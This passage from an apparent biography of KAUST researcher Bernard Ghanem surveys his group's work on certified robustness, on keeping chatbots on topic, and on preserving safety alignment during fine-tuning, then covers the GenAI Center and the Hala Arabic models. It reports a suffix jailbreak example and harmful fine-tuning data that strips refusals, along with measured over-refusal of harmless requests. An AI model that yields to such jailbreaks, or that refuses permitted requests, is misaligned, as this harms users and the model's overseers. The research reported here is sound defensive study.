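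ANCER took 147 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, compared with 110 for fixed noise. It also needs a store of earlier images. The store takes longer to search as it grows, and it can make an answer depend on the order in which images arrive. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use, where speed matters less. They suggest using faster search methods and emptying the store whenever the model is updated. For a fair comparison with methods that have no store, they reported results in which the classifier gives no answer whenever two regions overlap.

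### Rotations, scaling and shifts

Turning a photograph by a few degrees greatly changes many pixel values, so the turned image falls far outside any ball these methods can certify. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to the deformation instead of the pixel values. To certify rotation, the program turns the image by many random angles between −λ and λ and takes the majority answer. That answer is certified for any rotation up to λ(pA − pB). With λ = 18 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the limit is 15.3 degrees.

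The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Deformation | Dataset | DeformRS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| Rotation up to 10° | ImageNet | 39.0 | 33.0 |
| Scaling up to 20% | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 58.4 |
| Scaling up to 15% | ImageNet | 42.8 | 31.0 |
| Shift up to 5 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| Shift up to 5 pixels | ImageNet | 48.2 | 63.3 |

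Most of the earlier methods defined the attack somewhat differently, so small differences in the table mean little. The paper treats only one as directly comparable, and that method certified 21.8 percent on CIFAR-10 rotations. The paper attributes the poor result for shifts on ImageNet to a badly trained network, which was right only about 52 percent of the time even with no shift.

The best results came from training a separate network for each deformation. A certificate for rotation does not cover fog or a sticker on a road sign. The group also trained a single network for combinations of deformations, and with it certified 50.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images against a combined rotation of up to 10 degrees, a 20 percent change of scale and a shift of about 5 pixels. A still more general version lets every pixel move independently, but its certificate covers only deformations too small to see.

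### Keeping a language model on topic

A limit on changes to the input is less useful for a chatbot, because its users can type anything. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put the limit on the output instead, seeking a bound on the probability of an off-topic answer that holds for every possible prompt. Their example is a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. Cornelius Emde of Oxford led the work, partly during an internship at KAUST. Ghanem is the seventh of the nine authors and Bibi the last.

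Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer, and the program compares the probability that each model gives it. The guide does not see the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence it directly. If the main model's probability is too many times higher than the guide's, the program rejects the answer and asks for another. After T rejections it declines to reply. For an answer y with N tokens, the probability that the system produces it is at most

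2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer and k sets how strict the test is.

Suppose k = 5 and T = 1, so that the main model's probability for each token may be up to 2⁵ = 32 times the guide's. The main model generates a ten-token answer about tax, with a probability of 0.5 for each token. The guide, trained on medicine, gives each token 0.001. The ratio is 500, so the program rejects the answer. An attacker could get it through only with a prompt that lowers the main model's probability to about 0.032 per token, but then the model would almost never generate the answer, because its total probability would be 0.032¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A medical answer with probabilities per token of 0.5 from the main model and 0.05 from the guide has a ratio of 10 and passes.

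Ghanem and his coauthors tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models were Gemma-2-2b for the first two subjects and Llama-3-8B for medicine. The guides had between 34 and 184 million weights. With k set so that the program wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic text, at least 95 percent of the off-topic samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

Tighter bounds reduce accuracy. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent. The share of answers that were correct and passed the filter was 66.7 percent with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 percent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

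The bound applies to each answer separately, so the probabilities of many off-topic answers can still add up. A million such answers, each with a probability of up to 10⁻⁹, could together have a probability of one in a thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden answers, and they report the largest bound in a finite test set.

Because the guide is not given the prompt, it can also miss answers that are wrong only in context. A tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns, but the program might also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower. The authors suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer. They also say that VALID probably cannot align a model, since a small guide often cannot tell a sentence from its opposite.

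### Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

Safety alignment trains a language model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data for a particular use, can undo this alignment even when the new data is harmless. People can also deliberately remove a model's refusals, and Ghanem's group has worked on defences against that.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety during fine-tuning as a problem of continual learning, which means training a model on a sequence of tasks without it forgetting what it learned earlier. Safety is the first task and the customer's data is the second. Lama Alssum and Hani Itani of KAUST contributed equally, and Ghanem is the last author, after Torr and Bibi. The GenAI Center funded this work and partly funded Emde's.

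The researchers imagined a company that lets customers upload data to fine-tune its model. They aligned Llama 2 (7 billion weights) with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code. They mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, as judged by another model.

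After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the attack success rate was 66.0 percent for mathematics, 46.4 for code and 6.2 for film reviews. The authors compared six continual-learning methods, including:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps some safety examples along with the aligned model's output scores for them, and penalises the model for departing from those scores.
- A-GEM also keeps safety examples, and removes the part of each training step that would make the model worse on them.
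- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the customer's data.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety.

DER cut the attack success rate to 0.7 percent or less on all three tasks. The mathematics score fell from 24.8 to 22.0 percent. With EWC, the attack success rate was 44.8 percent after mathematics training.

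In a harder test, 10 percent of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The paper compared three of its methods with three existing defences, SafeInstr, Lisa and SafeLoRA. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
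| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Lisa had a lower attack success rate than DER on mathematics and code, although DER kept slightly more of the new skill on both. Alssum and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they conclude that DER outperforms the existing defences. The case for DER is stronger when more of the data is harmful. When 30 percent was harmful, the attack success rate on mathematics was 4.8 percent for DER, 7.1 percent for Lisa and 59.9 percent for LwF.

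Results on other models were mixed. With Mistral-7B, the rate was 7.1 percent for DER and 19.5 percent for Lisa. With Gemma-2B, Lisa was safer (0.6 percent against 4.0) but scored only 21.0 percent on mathematics, compared with 32.6 percent for DER. All three models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the much larger models now in use.

DER also made the model too cautious. It refused between 9 and 16 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 3 percent with LwF. Unlike the smoothing papers and VALID, *Unforgotten Safety* offers no certificate. Its results cover the models' responses to three sets of harmful requests, and a different attack might still succeed.

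## Directing AI research at KAUST, honours and public statements, from about 2020

Ghanem's first university-wide post was in the KAUST AI Initiative, a programme to build up AI research and teaching. Wolfgang Heidrich was its founding interim director. Ghanem later became interim lead. The date is unclear, but he had the title by 28 April 2021, when he gave the talk *The AI Initiative at KAUST*.

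KAUST then hired a permanent director, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was due to start on 1 October 2021, according to KAUST (2021). Schmidhuber had co-invented long short-term memory, a neural network design that speech and translation programs relied on for years. His first tasks at KAUST were to recruit professors and students, develop courses and work with companies and public bodies. Ghanem was already deputy director when KAUST reported the appointment on 21 September. He still held that post in 2023, when he chaired a KAUST session on national AI partnerships with speakers from the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the oil company Saudi Aramco. In April 2024, KAUST's *Leadership* still listed Schmidhuber as director and Ghanem as deputy director.

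Their order is reversed in the GenAI Center, where Ghanem is chair and Schmidhuber co-chair. KAUST set it up together with centres for health, food security and renewable energy. All four began work on 1 July 2024, according to TheLens' *A New Era Begins*, although KAUST did not announce them in a press release until September. DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a speaker page for a June 2026 conference, still lists him as co-chair. Ghanem's current KAUST profile does not mention the AI Initiative.

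### The plan for a "GenAI Factory"

Generative AI produces new material, such as text, images or designs for molecules. Most of it relies on foundation models, which developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to particular uses. The GenAI Center's central group, the GenAI Factory, is to build general models, and specialists elsewhere in the university are to adapt them to four fields. These fields match the Saudi government's research priorities under Vision 2030, its plan to remake the country's economy.

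KAUST (2024) described the plan that September and named a professor to lead each part. Ghanem had described the intended uses in more detail in July, in Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's KAUST is pushing the envelope on Generative AI possibilities* (2024). The table combines the two accounts.

| Part | Lead | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI Factory | Peter Richtarik | General models and good training practice |
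| Health | Xin Gao | Reading clinical images; designing drugs for the Arab population |
| Sustainability | Matthew McCabe | Satellite data for farming, ecosystems and weather |
| Energy and industry | Magnus Rueping | Chemical reactions and new materials |
| Economies of the future | Peter Wonka | Tutoring, business and government services |
| Adoption | David Pugh | Tools for non-experts, training and outreach |

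The chemistry plan is the most specific. The center would use models to search for the reaction conditions that give the best result, and would connect models to a robotic laboratory to discover new materials faster.

Sharing a general model makes sense because training one from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. But the specialists could start from models that companies and other universities release for free. The Factory therefore has to offer something those models lack, such as better Arabic, lower running costs or more reliable behaviour, all of which Ghanem named as aims in 2024.

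### Results by late 2026

Most of what the center has published about itself concerns plans. In Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's KAUST is building the tools, talent, and vision* (2025), Wonka said the center had 30 faculty members and described a year of discussing possible projects with Saudi industries. He said KAUST would judge practical success by start-ups, patents and outside collaborations, among other things, but gave no figures for any of them. (Wonka leads one part of the initiative, not all of it as the article says.) In February 2026 a delegation from King Abdulaziz University (2026) met the center and other KAUST groups, and left with a plan for joint research and summer programmes.

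The center's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, had no public models in October 2025, according to KAUST. This understates the center's output, because researchers often release models under their own names. Its clearest results are papers it has funded, including *Unforgotten Safety* and Emde's work on keeping chatbots on topic, which it funded in part. KAUST's selection as a FIFA research institute, another success of the period, seems to be the work of Ghanem's lab rather than the center. KAUST (2026) announced it in February as the fifth such institute worldwide, and Giancola, in *FIFA Research Institute*, traces its origin to SoccerNet.

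The center also paid for Hala, a family of Arabic language models by Hammoud, Zbeeb and Ghanem (2025), in *Hala Technical Report*. The paper's acknowledgements give the center's award number. Its starting point is a shortage of instruction data, the examples of requests and good answers that teach a model to be a useful assistant. English has millions of such examples and Arabic far fewer, so the group translated them:

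1. They took a large translation model from the company Cohere and stored its weights in less precise numbers, which doubled its speed without any measurable loss of quality.
2. With it they translated 405,000 English requests and their answers into Arabic.
3. They added about 440,000 ready-made sentence pairs, which a small model had picked out of a million as correct translations.
4. On all this they trained a translator with only 1.2 billion weights, cheap enough to run on a very large scale.
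5. The small translator converted further English collections, for a total of about 4.5 million Arabic examples.
6. They fine-tuned four existing models on the result and merged each with its original version.

The group tested the small translator on 500 exam questions, measuring how closely each translation matched the wording of a reference version on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the translator's score from 16.0 to 48.2, compared with 53.1 for Cohere's much larger model.

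The merging in step 6 is meant to keep skills that fine-tuning might damage. It treats the weights of the two models as two arrows and takes the point halfway along the arc between them:

w = (w₁ + w₂) × sin(θ/2) / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the arrows. For the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the angle is 90 degrees and the result is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 like the originals. A plain average would give (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its original, so in practice the two methods give similar results.

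The table shows the average score on six Arabic benchmarks, in percent.

| Number of weights | Original model | Hala |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 34.3 | 41.9 |
| 700 million | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| 9 billion | 69.2 | 69.9 |

The gain shrinks as the models get larger. The largest one started from Fanar, a model from Qatar that already handled Arabic well, and improved by only 0.7 points. Its score on MadinahQA, a test of Arabic language and grammar, fell from 73.3 to 70.4 percent. Training on translated Arabic might be the reason, but the group did not test this.

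Hammoud and colleagues report that Hala has the best average score in both size classes. In the smaller class, its lead over the next model is also 0.7 points, but that model is a version of the Chinese Qwen that had not yet had instruction training. They left out the one benchmark in the usual set that needs another model to judge the answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Hala writes Arabic, although writing good answers is the main purpose of instruction data.

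Hala's strongest point is its low cost, about $1,000 for training and $500 for translation. In the version of *Hala Technical Report* they presented at a workshop in March 2026, Hammoud, Zbib and Ghanem (2026) list the restriction to small models as a limitation, which they attribute to the expense of larger ones. Hala fits the center's promise of Arabic models and efficient training, but it is not yet an example of the Factory at work, because every model in it was adapted from someone else's.

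### Awards and conference offices

Ghanem's 2015 Google Faculty Research Award, which supported ActivityNet, was the first in the Middle East and North Africa for machine perception, according to an earlier KAUST biography. In 2020 he received the Abdul Hameed Shoman Foundation's Arab Researchers Award for big data and machine learning. In 2024 he received a Google Research Award for a project on how researchers set up and evaluate continual learning, which his group applied to safety a year later. In July 2024 KAUST also reported $100,000 in Google seed grants for projects by Ghanem and two colleagues. This may be the same award, although KAUST said the grants supported multilingual and multimodal machine learning.

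His current profile also lists eight best-paper awards: CVPR in 2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023, the European vision conference ECCV in 2018 and 2020, its international counterpart ICCV in 2021, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The earlier biography describes the first four as awards "for workshops", and KAUST's *Prof. Bernard Ghanem* later uses the same words for six. The current profile gives only a conference and a year for each award, so a reader could easily take them for the main prizes of those conferences, which are among the highest honours in the field.

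A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, held alongside the main conference, with its own organisers and prize. Its best paper is chosen from perhaps a few dozen, while the main prize at CVPR goes to one or two papers out of thousands. The 2013 award went to the paper on American football formations and came, according to Ahuja's curriculum vitae, from the first IEEE workshop on computer vision in sports. The two awards from 2023 are probably also for workshop papers.

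His editorial and conference roles are better evidence of his standing among researchers. He has been an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, and an area chair at CVPR, ICCV, NeurIPS and other large conferences. Area chairs oversee the reviews for a batch of submitted papers.

He will be one of three programme chairs of ICCV 2029, alongside I. Reid and S. Song. Middle East AI News reported the appointment in July 2024, and it appears in TC PAMI's *Conferences*, the official list of the IEEE committee that co-sponsors the event. Programme chairs run the selection of papers. Philip Torr, Ghanem's collaborator at Oxford, is one of the general chairs. Ghanem's adviser Ahuja held similar offices, as a programme chair of CVPR in 1992 and a general chair of ICCV in 1998. The 2029 conference will take place in Dubai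 from 2 to 6 December, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai wins bid to host ICCV 2029!*

### Public statements on AI

Ghanem made his most direct public comment on AI safety in a September 2022 interview for Academic Positions, a careers site that featured KAUST as an employer. He warned that adversarial examples leave networks open to manipulation. His goal was to make deep learning certifiably safe, so that it could one day fly planes. That goal is still far off, because his group's certificates cover limited changes to a single image. He said of AI, "It is not the future anymore. It is the present," in an undated KAUST profile from about the same time.

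His fullest statement is the Arab News interview of July 2024, when the GenAI Center was less than three weeks old. Generative AI, he said, "is on its way to transform every aspect of our civilization". He expected it to add several hundred billion dollars to the world economy by 2030. He was more specific about what Saudi Arabia lacked:

- **Data.** Popular tools work well largely because their makers have so much data, and Saudi organisations could release more of theirs.
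- **Talent.** He wanted "GenAI for the masses", with short courses for non-experts mattering more than university degrees.
- **Hardware.** Without enough specialised chips, progress would slow and results would come too late.
- **Investment.** The country needed to put more money into products of its own that could compete internationally.

Ghanem made these remarks as a director presenting a new centre, and each need he named is also a reason to support it. His point about hardware is still easy to accept, since KAUST had several hundred high-end graphics processors in 2022, while the largest AI companies were using many thousands.

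On 18 July he also discussed the center's research, partnerships and training in a 42-minute audio interview, Middle East AI News' *KAUST's new Centre of Excellence in GenAI* (2024). At the launch event at KAUST, he said he hoped the center would help produce Saudi "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. He told the audience that people in the country had many great ideas, "but they need help to get there".

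Ghanem is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In his welcome message in KAUST's *Center of Excellence Generative AI*, he calls the technology's possible impact "staggering" and foresees a future in which "machines augment human ingenuity rather than replace it", but he gives no argument for this. Wonka was less sure in 2025, when he told Arab News that doctors' offices might end up with only robots or with human doctors who use AI tools.

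Ghanem also promised in the Arab News interview that the center would enforce "fairness, safety and trustworthiness" in its research, but he did not say how, or who would check. KAUST's plan includes a team for trustworthiness, and the center has since funded technical work on safety, so the promise has had some effect on what its researchers study. It is harder to tell whether it has changed how they build and release models. The Hala paper, for instance, reports scores on AraTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness in Arabic, but no test of whether fine-tuning weakened the models' refusals, the problem that *Unforgotten Safety* examined.

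In his printed interviews and his message as chair, Ghanem takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, or other researchers' open letters calling for limits on the technology. His technical papers do not establish his views either, since a researcher can work on keeping chatbots from answering harmful requests while holding almost any view on those questions.
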